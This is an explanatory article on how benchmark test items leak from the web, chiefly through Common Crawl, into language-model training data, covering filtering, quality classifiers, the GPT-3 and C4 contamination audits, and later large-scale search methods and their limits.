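# Benchmark contamination from Common Crawl in language model training

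## How test questions get from the web into training data

Benchmark contamination is the presence of a test's questions, or text close to them, in a language model's training data. It happens because researchers publish tests for these models on the public web, where developers also get much of their training text, largely through an archive called Common Crawl.

Common Crawl is a Californian non-profit that Gil Elbaz, a former Google employee, founded in 2007 to give researchers and small firms the kind of web data that only large technology companies had. It runs a crawler, a program that fetches web pages automatically, and gives away the results in dated releases, also called crawls. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 crawl contains 2.16 billion pages, about 371 tebibytes uncompressed, and that its whole archive contains over 300 billion pages.

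Common Crawl does very little to tidy this material. Its director told Baack (2024), in an interview for the Mozilla study *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich*, "I don't think we want to necessarily be curating the dataset". He reasoned that one user may need pages that another would throw away, for example to measure how common hate speech is. Spam is the main exception, because it can trap the crawler. Since 2025 Common Crawl has also offered optional quality labels to help users do their own filtering. Removing test questions is also left to whoever trains on the data.

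Baack reviewed 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that at least 30 were trained on a filtered version of Common Crawl. For several others, the developers disclosed too little to tell. Most developers used a version that someone else had filtered, so one team's decision about what to keep can affect many models.

### What contamination does to a test

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus. Later they grade it on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule, and its test set is the portion its makers reserve for grading. The score is meant to show how well a model handles a certain kind of problem, so the model must not have already seen the specific problems in the test set.

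Suppose a benchmark asks, "A full tank holds 240 litres and drains at 6 litres a minute. After how many minutes is it one quarter full?" A model new to the question has to work out that 180 litres must drain, which takes 30 minutes. But if the pretraining corpus included a page with the question followed by "30 minutes", the model was trained to produce that answer after those words. It may then answer correctly from recall, without doing the arithmetic, and the score would be the same. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that models can retrieve memorised answers on benchmarks meant to test reasoning.

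The page in this example is a case of input-and-label contamination because it contains both the question and the correct answer. A forum post in which a pupil asks about the tank and nobody replies would be input contamination, because it contains only the question. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) draw this distinction in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*. They regard a test set as unsuitable for grading a model once its labels are in the pretraining corpus. They are less concerned about inputs alone, but warn that these can also mislead when a model gets few or no worked examples before the test. In tasks such as summarisation, the label is a piece of prose, and a model that has seen it can learn to copy it.

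### The path of one question

The tank question first goes online in the benchmark's own file, with a thousand others, on GitHub or Hugging Face, where people share code and datasets. Then a blogger quotes the question to show what the benchmark is like, a tutoring site adds it to a quiz, and another research team reuses it in a new benchmark. Each copy gives the question another chance of ending up in training data.

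Whether the crawler fetches any of them depends largely on links. As Baack explains, Common Crawl picks pages from a database of known addresses, about 25 billion of them in August 2023, and ranks domains by harmonic centrality, which is higher when fewer link steps separate a domain from the others. It includes well-connected domains more reliably and takes more pages from them. A site can also block the crawler through its robots.txt file, as the New York Times and Facebook do. Common Crawl may therefore miss the tank question if it appears only on an obscure course page or a site that blocks crawling.

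A quiz page on a well-linked site may be crawled repeatedly. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (Common Crawl, 2026) describes a crawl of 2.14 billion pages, of which only 0.7 billion were at addresses new to the archive. The crawler had visited about two thirds of the pages before. Developers usually combine several crawls, so they can collect the same page more than once. However, the crawler returns less and less often to pages that seldom change (Common Crawl, 2026). A quiz page is likely to be one of these, so its absence from the latest crawl is weak evidence that it is absent from the archive.

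Common Crawl's crawler cuts off long pages, so if a benchmark is posted as one very long file, the items near the end can be lost. The limit has been 5 mebibytes since March 2025 and was 1 mebibyte before that, according to an erratum attached to Common Crawl's *Measuring what the crawler sees*.

The next step is to convert the web pages into plain text. Common Crawl supplies both the raw pages and extracted text, and some teams run their own extraction program on the raw pages. The tank question should still be usable after extraction, but a geometry problem that depends on a diagram would not be, because the archive keeps few images.

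Filtering removes much more. One widely used corpus, C4 (the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus), began as the English pages of the April 2019 crawl, and filtering reduced it from about 1.4 trillion tokens to 156 billion. According to Dodge and colleagues, the filters, among other rules, delete any line that lacks closing punctuation or has fewer than three words, and discard any page that has fewer than five sentences or contains a word from a list of obscenities. These rules keep the tank question, which ends with proper punctuation, but delete the line "30 minutes", which has two words and no full stop. Input-and-label contamination therefore becomes input contamination. The filters would have kept both lines if the answer had been written as "The answer is 30 minutes.", but if the page had contained nothing else, they would have discarded it for having fewer than five sentences.

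Deduplication, the removal of repeated or nearly repeated documents, should remove many copies of test questions, but it compares whole documents and so misses copies in otherwise different texts. It merges two captures of the same quiz page, but keeps both a quiz page and a blog post that share only one test question. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) started from an English web corpus in which near-deduplication across 99 crawls had removed 80% of the material. Godey and colleagues then used rehydration, which repeats a document in the training data according to how many duplicates it originally had, on the theory that people copy what is valuable. Because people also copy test questions, rehydration may restore some of the copies that deduplication removed.

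Before training, developers can search the corpus for benchmark text and delete it, an optional step called decontamination. Godey and colleagues, who built the French-English Gaperon models, are unusually frank about why they skipped it. They would be comparing their models with others whose makers had not decontaminated thoroughly, and they were not sure that decontaminating their own data was in their interest. Developers then choose how heavily to draw on each source of the remaining text. If they draw heavily on the source that contains the tank question, the model trains on that question more often.

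### How the items get onto the web

Dodge and colleagues describe two ways a benchmark can end up in a crawl. Its makers may have built it from text that was already on the web, as with the IMDB dataset of film reviews or the CNN/DailyMail dataset of news articles and summaries. Or someone may upload it after it is made, for instance to a GitHub repository for easy access. Keeping a benchmark file offline or behind a password helps prevent leakage through uploads, but a crawl can still collect source text that was public from the start.

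Test data uploaded to the web does not always end up in Common Crawl, which captures only a sample of web pages. Dodge and colleagues found much of GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language-understanding tests, openly available on GitHub. They searched the unfiltered crawl for phrases from those files and inspected the matches by hand, but none of the matching pages was the dataset. This result covers only classification tests in a single crawl from 2019.

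A much larger search let Xu and colleagues trace individual test items to the web pages containing them. Their tool, Infini-gram mini, finds exact strings in 46 terabytes of text, including three crawls from early 2025. They identify four causes of contamination: benchmarks drawn from the internet, quizzes and other benchmarks that reuse the items, papers and blogs that quote an item as an example, and items that happen to match text online. The table gives cases they traced.

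| Benchmark | Page that carried the item | Cause | Correct answer on the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME-2024 (competition mathematics) | Art of Problem Solving, a site that publishes the exam | Benchmark taken from the web | Yes |
| SWE-bench (software repair) | A record of proposed code changes | Benchmark taken from the web | No |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | A dataset on Hugging Face | Reuse in another benchmark | No |
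| GPQA (graduate-level science) | A blog post about AI tests | Quotation | No |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | A research paper | Quotation | Yes, reworded as a statement |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | A site of multiple-choice questions | Coincidence with an online source | Yes, with the options in another order |

Xu and colleagues report that the major source of the GSM8K items they found was a dataset made to test whether models can spot mistakes. It pairs GSM8K questions with faulty working and wrong final answers, so a model that memorised it would, if anything, do worse on GSM8K.

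Godey and colleagues found a quiz site that held a substantial part of MMLU's electrical engineering questions, with answers and explanations. They call this a leak, but the site and the benchmark may equally have drawn on the same older exam papers, which Xu and colleagues would call coincidence. The effect on the model is the same either way, but the distinction matters to a benchmark's makers because they can't keep a question secret if it was already in circulation when they collected it.

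### How quality filters raise the share of test items

The C4 rules filter text by its form. For many newer corpora, developers use a trained classifier to score each page's quality and keep only the highest-scoring pages. Godey and colleagues, whose paper appeared in the Findings of ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, suspected that these classifiers favour benchmark items. They had searched the training data of two generations of OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, and found about 1% of MMLU's questions in the first and 24% in the second. The developers had used a different classifier for each generation.

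To test the idea they hid 35 benchmark items in a large pile of ordinary web text. Fifteen came from MMLU, ten from GSM8K and ten from GPQA. Each became a document of its own, with the question, any answer options and the reference solution. The other 99,965 documents came from FineWeb, a corpus made from Common Crawl. Four classifiers then ranked all 100,000 documents by quality:

- the DCLM classifier, used for the second OLMo generation;
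- a "textbook" classifier, used for the first;
- the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which looks for educational value;
- Gaperon's own classifier.

The DCLM classifier placed every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5% of documents. If a developer keeps only that 5%, all of these items remain in a corpus one-twentieth the size, so their share of it rises by a factor of 20. In this experiment, the 25 items would go from 0.025% of the documents to 0.5%. Keeping the top 10% instead would raise their share by a factor of ten. The filter adds no copies, but because a training run has a fixed length, drawing on a smaller pool raises the chance of sampling any one remaining document accordingly.

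FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked the benchmark items consistently high, while Gaperon's did not raise their rank significantly. Godey and colleagues attribute the difference to what each classifier learned to favor. DCLM's learned to favor synthetic instructions with their responses, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, over general web pages. Both kinds of text tend to consist of a short question and a direct answer, as benchmark items do. FineWeb-Edu's learned from ratings of how useful a page would be for teaching in schools. Gaperon's learned from ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, which gave no special credit for resembling an exam.

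This explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate it, because the classifiers differ in design as well as in training data. The twentyfold figure also comes from only 25 items in an ideal form, each alone on its page with its solution attached. Many real leaks are messier. A GPQA question halfway down a long blog post will be kept or dropped based on the score of the whole post, and a question with no answer may score lower with a filter that favors solved problems. The factor of 20 shows what can happen to a clean question-and-answer page, a format common on quiz sites.

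Developers still have a reason to use such filters. In the experiment, the classifiers that ranked benchmark items highest were generally also the ones known to produce better models from a given amount of data. Developers judge "better" largely by benchmark scores, and a corpus full of exam-like text could raise those scores by teaching the subject matter and format or by including the test items themselves. Godey and colleagues took the opposite approach with their filter, and their models wrote more fluently than comparable ones but did worse on benchmarks, although they acknowledge that other choices in their training may have contributed.

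## What the GPT-3 and C4 audits found

Two early audits measured how much benchmark text gets through this process. OpenAI published one in 2020 with GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and Dodge and colleagues published the other, on C4, in 2021. OpenAI also tried to estimate how the overlap affected GPT-3's scores, which Dodge and colleagues did not attempt.

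OpenAI had reason to expect a good deal of overlap between GPT-3's training data and its test data. When it checked the previous model, GPT-2, it found that often only a few percent of the test data overlapped with the training data, too little to change the results much. But GPT-3's training data was about a hundred times larger, and much of it came from Common Crawl. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that a filtered version of 41 monthly crawls from 2016 to 2019 made up 60% of the training mix. The rest came from WebText2, a collection of web pages gathered by following links (22%), two collections of books (8% each) and English Wikipedia (3%).

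### How OpenAI tried to remove test items

Before training, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 13-grams, runs of 13 consecutive words, that also appeared in the benchmarks they planned to use, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. They cut out each match along with a 200-character window around it, which split the document into pieces. They threw away pieces shorter than 200 characters and dropped any document split into more than ten pieces.

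The tank question has 22 words, 13 of them in its first sentence. A quiz page with a word-for-word copy would therefore lose the question, and probably the answer next to it, but keep the rest of its text. A page with "6 litres per minute" instead of "6 litres a minute" would keep the question, because every run of 13 words in it includes the changed word.

Brown and colleagues at first deleted a whole document after a single match, which removed too many long documents. For example, a book could be deleted because a Wikipedia article in a test set quoted one line of it. They also decided to ignore any 13-gram that appeared in more than ten training documents, since most of these were well-known phrases or legal boilerplate. The exemption is sensible for boilerplate, but it also applies to test questions copied onto more than ten pages, which the model could be trained on many times.

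The filter also had a bug that made it fail on long documents such as books, so some of the detected overlap stayed in the training data. Brown and colleagues discovered this only after training, when they checked the benchmarks for remaining overlap. Training GPT-3 had taken several thousand petaflop/s-days (one is a day of computing at a quadrillion operations per second), and they judged it too expensive to repeat. Instead, they tried to measure how much the remaining overlap had affected the scores.

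### The overlap test

For this second search, they chose the n-gram length, N, separately for each benchmark. They set N to the 5th percentile of item length in words, so only about 5% of the items were shorter. For ordinary tasks, they set a minimum of 8, because shorter runs matched too often by chance, and a maximum of 13, to keep the computation manageable. For artificial word puzzles, whose items are very short, they went as low as 2. They called an item dirty if it shared at least one N-gram with any training document, and clean otherwise.

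Brown and colleagues meant this rule to be strict, so that they could trust the clean items. It therefore flags many items that did not leak in any useful sense, because matching an eight-word phrase from the question is enough, whether or not the answer is nearby. They also searched their full corpus, although GPT-3 was trained on only about 40% of the filtered Common Crawl documents, so some dirty items may have matched only documents that were not used in training.

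"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" compared GPT-3's score on clean benchmark items, those with no detected overlap with the training data, with its score on the whole benchmark. If the clean score was lower, contamination might have inflated the full-benchmark score.

PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, shows how the comparison works. Each item gives a practical goal and two possible solutions, and the model must pick the one that would work. The rule flagged 526 of 1,838 items, or 28.6%, as dirty. GPT-3 answered 89.9% of the dirty items correctly and 79.3% of the clean ones, a gap of 10.6 points. Its overall score was 82.3%, only 3 points above its clean score.

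The overall score is an average of the dirty and clean scores, weighted by how many items are in each group:

overall = dirty share × dirty score + (1 − dirty share) × clean score

Subtracting the clean score from both sides gives:

overall − clean = dirty share × (dirty score − clean score)

For PIQA, multiplying the share of dirty items by the gap between dirty and clean scores gives 0.286 × 10.6, or 3.0 points, which is the difference between the overall and clean scores. The same arithmetic holds for any score that is a simple average over items. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call this difference the estimated performance gain. It is useful for estimating how far contamination may have inflated a published score. It is a poor guide to how much better the model does on an item it may have seen, because even a large gap barely changes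 the overall score when few items are dirty. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best ending for a story or a set of instructions, the gap was 7 points, but only 1.5% of items were dirty, so the overall score was 0.1 points above the clean one.

The table gives these and other results from the GPT-3 audit. The scores are percentages of correct answers, except those for DROP and QuAC, which are F1 scores. F1 gives partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one.

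| Benchmark | Dirty items | All items | Dirty score | Clean score | Overall score | Overall minus clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 526 | 1,838 | 89.9 | 79.3 | 82.3 | 3.0 |
| HellaSwag | 152 | 10,042 | 86.2 | 79.2 | 79.3 | 0.1 |
| Winograd | 164 | 273 | 90.2 | 86.2 | 88.6 | 2.4 |
| LAMBADA | 2,209 | 5,153 | 86.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 | 0.4 |
| DROP | 8,898 | 9,536 | 37.0 | 29.5 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
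| QuAC | 7,315 | 7,353 | 44.3 | 54.1 | 44.3 | −9.8 |
| Anagrams 2 | 705 | 10,000 | 76.2 | 37.4 | 40.2 | 2.8 |

### Memory or easier questions

PIQA's gap is much too large to be chance with this many items, but GPT-3 could have produced it without memorising anything, because the dirty items may be easier. Brown and colleagues note that the PIQA test set came out after they had assembled their training data, and that its labels are hidden. However, they found that the training data contained some of the web pages that PIQA's writers had worked from. According to *PIQA* (2019), the paper that introduced the benchmark, the writers received prompts from instructables.com, a site where people post instructions for everything from cooking to car repair. If a writer copied a phrase from one of these pages, the item would be dirty, and it might also be more ordinary and so easier to answer.

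To test whether GPT-3 had memorised PIQA answers, Brown and colleagues repeated the comparison with a model 25 times smaller, which could memorise much less. Its score fell by a similar amount on the clean items. If GPT-3 had been recalling answers, the smaller model would probably have benefited less from the dirty items. Singh and colleagues later supported this reasoning by finding that larger models make better use of contamination where they still have room to improve. Brown and colleagues concluded that the drop was more likely to have occurred because the dirty items were easier, but said they could not prove this and marked the PIQA result with an asterisk.

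The word puzzles show that scores on dirty and clean items can differ widely even when nothing has leaked. In one puzzle, GPT-3 had to unscramble the letters of a word, and it solved 76.2% of the dirty items but only 37.4% of the clean ones. Brown and colleagues examined the matches in these puzzles and found mostly palindromes and trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak", not solved puzzles from the test, so the rule had marked the easiest items as dirty.

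Later models have shown the same pattern on PIQA. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) applied the GPT-3 test to another model, FLAN, and again found a lower score on PIQA's clean items. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) used a revised method and also reports high estimates of both PIQA's contamination and the resulting gain in score. These results don't show whether models do better on the contaminated items because they memorized them or because those items are easier. The models probably trained on many of the same how-to pages, and easier items would be easier for all of them.

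### What the other matches were

Three reading tests, QuAC, SQuAD2 and DROP, initially looked much more contaminated than PIQA because the rule flagged over 90% of the items in each. In these tests, the model reads a passage and answers questions about it. Brown and colleagues inspected matches from all three by hand and found, every time, that the training data contained the source passage but not the questions and answers. This is mild input contamination, since the test gives the model the passage anyway.

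The scores on these tests are also hard to interpret because so few clean items were left. QuAC had only 38, and GPT-3 scored almost ten points higher on them than on the dirty ones. On DROP it scored 7.5 points lower on the clean items. Brown and colleagues attributed this drop to the remaining items being of a slightly different kind.

The GPT-3 paper reports similar false positives in translation. Its overlap rule flagged a quarter of one German–English test set, but the matches were mostly news snippets in a single language. None of the flagged examples appeared alongside its translation in the training data.

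The Winograd result is harder to dismiss. A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun, and the model has to choose what the pronoun refers to. Brown and colleagues found 132 of these schemas in the training data, though in a different format from the one they used in the test. They report the share of dirty items as 45% in the main text but as 164 of 273, or 60%, in the appendix table, and do not explain the difference. If each schema counts as one item, the table is more plausible, because 45% of 273 is about 123, fewer than the 132 they found. The gap between dirty and clean items was 4 points, which could easily be chance in a test this small. They marked this result with an asterisk too.

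LAMBADA offers better evidence about real leaks. The model reads a passage and supplies its last word, so a complete copy of the passage contains both the question and the answer. The rule flagged 43% of the items, and Brown and colleagues judged that a substantial part of this was genuine contamination. Yet GPT-3 did only 0.9 points better on the dirty items. Brown and colleagues note that their fill-in-the-blank format rules out the simplest kind of recall, where the model continues a text it has seen. Without blanks, the gap was slightly larger, at 1.3 points. If the dirty and clean items were about equally hard, contamination accounts for very little of GPT-3's 18-point gain over the previous best LAMBADA score.

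For some benchmarks, no useful comparison was possible. Language-modelling tests measure how well a model predicts a running text, so if the text is in the training data, the whole test has leaked. Brown and colleagues found four such tests based on Wikipedia, along with the Children's Book Test, almost entirely in their training data and did not report results on them. They also left out the One Billion Word benchmark because of heavy overlap. They used the Penn Tree Bank instead, a collection of text that predates the modern internet. The leaks in the omitted benchmarks were the most complete in the audit, and they probably came more from the Wikipedia and book collections than from Common Crawl.

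### What Brown and colleagues concluded

A quarter of the benchmarks had more than half of their items flagged, but in most cases GPT-3's score hardly changed when Brown and colleagues left those items out. They also saw no relation between the share of items flagged in a benchmark and the change in score. They concluded that either their method had greatly overestimated contamination or contamination had little effect on performance.

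If most of the dirty items were false alarms, the audit shows little about the effect of training a model on real test questions with their answers. The inspections offer some support for this reading. Among the benchmarks with high overlap but little change in score, Brown and colleagues often found either no real contamination or contamination that did not give away the answer, though LAMBADA was a notable exception.

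*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* also acknowledges that the clean items might differ in difficulty from the rest. If they were easier, that could hide a real benefit from memorisation. The paper considers this unlikely because so many of the differences between clean and full benchmark scores were close to zero, and because small models, which memorise less, showed much the same differences.

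The many near-zero results are weaker evidence than they seem, however. In 16 of the 42 rows of their table, no more than 8% of items were dirty. On those benchmarks, even a 10-point advantage on dirty items would raise the overall score by less than one point. The comparison with small models is stronger evidence, since differences in difficulty should affect models of every size, while memorisation should mostly help the large ones. It supports the conclusion that leaks did not greatly distort most of GPT-3's reported scores, but does not establish that a leaked answer has no effect on the model's performance on that item.

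### What Dodge and colleagues counted in C4

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's training data, so outsiders could not repeat the company's audit. C4 was easier to study because it came from a single crawl and its makers had published the scripts for building it. Running those scripts cost thousands of dollars, but Dodge and colleagues put a copy of the finished corpus online with a searchable index. Developers had already used C4 to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of the time.

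Dodge and colleagues also used a different rule, which counted a match only if the whole search text appeared in C4, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A page with only the first sentence of the tank question would not count, though it would make the question dirty under the GPT-3 rule. Exact matching gives fewer false alarms from shared phrases, but it misses a copy with one word changed.

Contamination rates depend heavily on the corpus searched and on what counts as a match. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, appears in both audits. Brown and colleagues flagged 60% of its items, and Dodge and colleagues flagged 2.4%. The two audits used different parts of the benchmark, and GPT-3's data included Wikipedia as a separate source, so the matching rule cannot account for the entire difference.

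Dodge and colleagues first searched C4 for target texts, the passages a model is supposed to write in tasks such as summarisation. They found between 1.87% and 24.88% of them, depending on the benchmark. Both figures come from TIFU, a set of Reddit posts with summaries, the lower for its long summaries and the higher for its short ones. Single sentences generally turned up more often than longer texts, as one would expect with exact matching. Some short matches could be coincidences, but Dodge and colleagues stress that those from XSum, a set of one-sentence news summaries, were not. They found 15.49% of XSum's summaries in C4, and the examples they print are specific reports of court cases, medical trials and football transfers. They searched only for the summaries, so the count does not establish that the article being summarised was on the same page.

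Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for items from LAMA, which tests whether a model knows facts by having it fill in a missing word in a sentence. With the correct word filled in, 4.6% of the sentences in one part of LAMA and 5.7% in another were in C4. These matches contain both the question and the answer, and they warn that a model could get such items right by retrieving the sentence. Whether that makes the score invalid depends on what the test is meant to measure. A model has to learn facts from its training data, but repeating a sentence is weak evidence that it could use the same fact in another context.

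Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the inputs of GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, without their labels. The highest and lowest figures both came from QNLI, where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. C4 contained 53.6% of the sentences but only 1.8% of the questions. The sentences come from Wikipedia, so they were on the web before the benchmark existed. Because the sentences and questions were counted separately, even the 1.8% does not show that a question appeared with its sentence or the correct label.

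All these figures measure the presence of benchmark data in the corpus. Dodge and colleagues did not compare any model's scores on matched and unmatched items, so their audit does not estimate how much contamination raised the scores of models trained on C4.

### How later papers misreported the C4 audit

In *NLP Evaluation in trouble*, Sainz, Campos and colleagues (2023) write that Dodge and colleagues showed that C4 contains the test splits of several benchmarks "that were crawled from GitHub". Dodge and colleagues reported nearly the opposite, stating that they did not observe input-and-label contamination from datasets hosted on the web. The GitHub files in their appendix are the copies of GLUE and SuperGLUE that they looked for in the unfiltered crawl and did not find.

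*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* found many GLUE inputs in C4 and named GitHub uploads as a possible route for contamination. Some readers understandably take this to mean that the test files were found in C4 with their labels, but a matching input can be a Wikipedia sentence that someone later used in a test.

Sainz and colleagues distinguish raw text contamination, where a model has seen the text behind a test, from annotation contamination, where it has seen the labels. They say that annotation contamination of a test set completely invalidates the experiment. The QNLI sentences are a case of raw text contamination, but a reader of Sainz and colleagues' summary would assume that C4 contained labelled test sets.

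*A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) is less misleading but blurs the same distinction. It reports that Dodge and colleagues studied both kinds of contamination and found levels from under 2% to over 50%. The figure over 50% comes only from QNLI's unlabelled sentences. When the search included the answer, the highest figure was 24.88%.

The correction does not rule out crawls that include answers alongside questions. Xu and colleagues found that most dirty items in newer corpora had exact matches for both the question and the answer.

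## Later searches of crawl data and what they miss

Dodge and colleagues could search C4 because filtering had left it fairly small. A whole crawl now takes up hundreds of tebibytes. Scanning that much text for every benchmark question is impractical, so later researchers searched lists of web addresses or built an index of the text.

### Searching by web address

In *An Open-Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, Li, Guerin and Lin (2023) searched with Bing instead of reading the crawls themselves. They joined each multiple-choice question to its correct answer and searched for the combined text. A page counted as a match if it contained roughly three quarters of that text, by a measure that tolerates inserted words and different word forms. They then looked up the addresses of matching pages in Common Crawl's index of addresses, which took up only 2.5 terabytes. The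 searches cost about $900.

The share of flagged items ranged from 1.1% for Winogrande, a set of pronoun puzzles that people wrote from scratch, to 45.8% for C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions. For MMLU it was 29.1%. Most of the matches included both the question and the answer, but a search phrase that contains the answer is more likely to find such pages.

If a page's address is in the index, the crawler fetched the page at some point, but the question may have been added later. Bing also can't find pages that have since disappeared, so Li and colleagues may have overestimated how quickly contamination grew. They flagged 8.7% of MMLU for 2017 to 2020 and 29.1% for October 2020 to October 2023, but more of the older pages would have gone offline before they searched. They also could not check reading tests with long passages, because search engines limit query length.

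### How Infini-gram mini scores an item

Xu and colleagues searched the text itself with Infini-gram mini, which uses an FM-index, a structure that biologists use to search genomes. The index stores the text in a rearranged form from which a program can recover the original, and compression makes it 44% as large as the text. The program can count a string's occurrences in seconds without reading through the corpus.

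To score a test item, they cut it into overlapping 50-character substrings, one starting at each word, and look up each one:

share found = substrings that occur in the corpus ÷ all substrings in the item

An item is dirty if at least 80% of its substrings occur in the corpus, clean if fewer than 20% do, and suspicious in between. An item with 40 substrings is dirty if 34 of them occur in the corpus (85%), suspicious if 30 do (75%), and clean if seven do (17.5%).

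Xu and colleagues scored 24 benchmarks this way, sampling 1,000 items from any test set larger than that. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for six of them. The Pile is a training corpus from 2020, and DCLM-baseline is a filtered corpus that draws on about a decade of crawls up to 2022. The other two columns each cover a single, unfiltered crawl from early 2025. ARC-Challenge contains school science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard questions from specialists.

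| Benchmark | Items checked | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | CC-2025-05 | CC-2025-08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1,000 | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,000 | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| SQuAD | 1,000 | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| GPQA | 448 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| AIME-2024 | 30 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 881 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The Pile and DCLM-baseline lack GPQA and AIME-2024, as expected, since both benchmarks are newer than the corpora. Both had begun to appear in crawl data by early 2025. Most of the older benchmarks are more contaminated in DCLM-baseline than in the other corpora. Xu and colleagues attribute this to DCLM-baseline's size and its selection of high-quality pages from many crawls.

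They then had GPT-4o mini sort the dirty items by whether the answer appeared along with the question. It found the exact question and answer together for 82.6% of dirty items in DCLM-baseline and 58% in CC-2025-05. It found the question without the answer for another 10.9% in DCLM-baseline and 30.2% in CC-2025-05. The model received only about 850 characters around one matching substring, so it would have missed an answer key at the bottom of a long page.

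Part of the gap between 82.6% and 58% comes from differences in which benchmarks leaked. Passages from SQuAD and CoQA, another reading test, make up about 28% of the dirty items in DCLM-baseline but only about 9% in CC-2025-05. A SQuAD answer is always a phrase from the passage, so any full copy of the passage contains it, even if nobody posted the question. CC-2025-05 also has many more GSM8K items, most of which leaked without the correct answer.

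### What the headline figures measure

The most striking figure in the table is 40.1% for SQuAD, which also appeared in the abstract of the paper's first version. For reading tests, Xu and colleagues searched for the passage, not the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so the figure largely reflects web pages repeating Wikipedia text. Brown and colleagues found the same mild contamination in GPT-3's reading tests.

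The later version of the paper, from November 2025, covers 83 terabytes of text. In it, Xu and colleagues report a new maximum of 74.2% for GSM8K. This result is more serious because they searched for the questions themselves, but it comes from a single crawl. Their public bulletin, the *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, gives rates for six crawls from the first half of 2025. As of August 2026, it included none newer than CC-2025-26.

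| Benchmark | CC-2025-05 | CC-2025-08 | CC-2025-13 | CC-2025-18 | CC-2025-21 | CC-2025-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 5.0 | 0.8 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 74.2 | 7.3 |
| SQuAD | 2.7 | 33.0 | 10.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| AIME-2024 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 13.3 |
| MMLU | 13.5 | 9.0 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 11.7 | 9.2 |

GSM8K's contamination rate went from 0.7% to 74.2% and back to 7.3% within three crawls. The most likely explanation is that the crawler happened to fetch one or a few pages containing most of the test set. MGSM, a multilingual benchmark that reuses 250 of GSM8K's questions, jumped to 72.8% in the crawl where GSM8K reached 74.2%. MMLU's rate is much steadier, as expected if its questions are scattered over many quiz sites. A developer who combines dozens of crawls will probably include the heavily contaminated one, so the highest rate may matter more than the average.

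AIME-2024 has only 30 problems, so its rates of 10% and 40% represent three and twelve problems. One page from a competition site can move the rate by several points. The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The rate for GSM8K in CC-2025-05 is 5.5% in the paper's main table, 7.6% in its detailed counts and 5.0% on the bulletin.

Developers filter these crawls and often decontaminate them before training, so none of them is any model's actual training set. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes searching all the models' training data for runs of eight tokens that also occur in benchmark questions. The developers extended each match as far as possible, gave more weight to rare wording and deleted the documents with the highest scores. They call contamination rare, with a rate of 0.01% or less in 35 of the 37 datasets that had any match, but they also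 count 172,000 near-exact matches among those they removed. The rate per training document can therefore be tiny even when the data contains a large share of a benchmark's questions.

Filtering can also worsen contamination, since some quality filters favour pages that look like exam questions. DCLM-baseline is a better guide to contamination in training data than a raw crawl because developers train on it. Its 27.7% contamination rate for MMLU is close to the 24% that Godey and colleagues found in the training data of the second OLMo generation.

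The contamination rate a search finds also depends on how much of the corpus it covers. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) applied GPT-3's 13-gram rule to samples of up to a million documents from each of four corpora. In every sample, nine of the twelve benchmarks had matches for fewer than 0.3% of their items. A million documents is a tiny part of a modern corpus, so these low rates are consistent with the much higher rates that Xu and colleagues found in full searches.

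### False alarms and missed copies

Overlap rules flag some items that never leaked. For example, "Where do you buy vegetables?" is a question in CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but Xu and colleagues found the same words in a page of unrelated dialogue. Their judge classified 1% of dirty items in DCLM-baseline and 3% in CC-2025-05 as false alarms of this kind, mostly very short questions.

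Missed copies are probably the bigger problem for this method because it needs an exact match, including capital letters. The tank question has 13 substrings of 50 characters. If a website changes "6 litres a minute" to "6 litres per minute", only three of the 13 (23%) still match, and the question counts as suspicious instead of dirty.

The dirty rate may also understate how much of HellaSwag leaked. Xu and colleagues found no dirty HellaSwag items in DCLM-baseline, but classed 34% as suspicious. Li and colleagues, whose rule allowed small changes, flagged 12.4% of the benchmark.

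Searches that tolerate changes in wording find more matches. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that accepts substituted words, and lists 36 benchmark items that only the tolerant search flagged as dirty. After checking them by hand, the researchers labelled many as semantic contamination. One is an MMLU question about the two most common causes of food-borne illness in the United States and Europe, which they matched to a sentence naming the bacteria and viruses responsible. That sentence gives the answer, but it also states an ordinary fact that a model trained on broad text should be able to reproduce. For factual tests in general, Singh and colleagues would count a verbatim copy of the question as contamination, but probably not another sentence that states the same fact.

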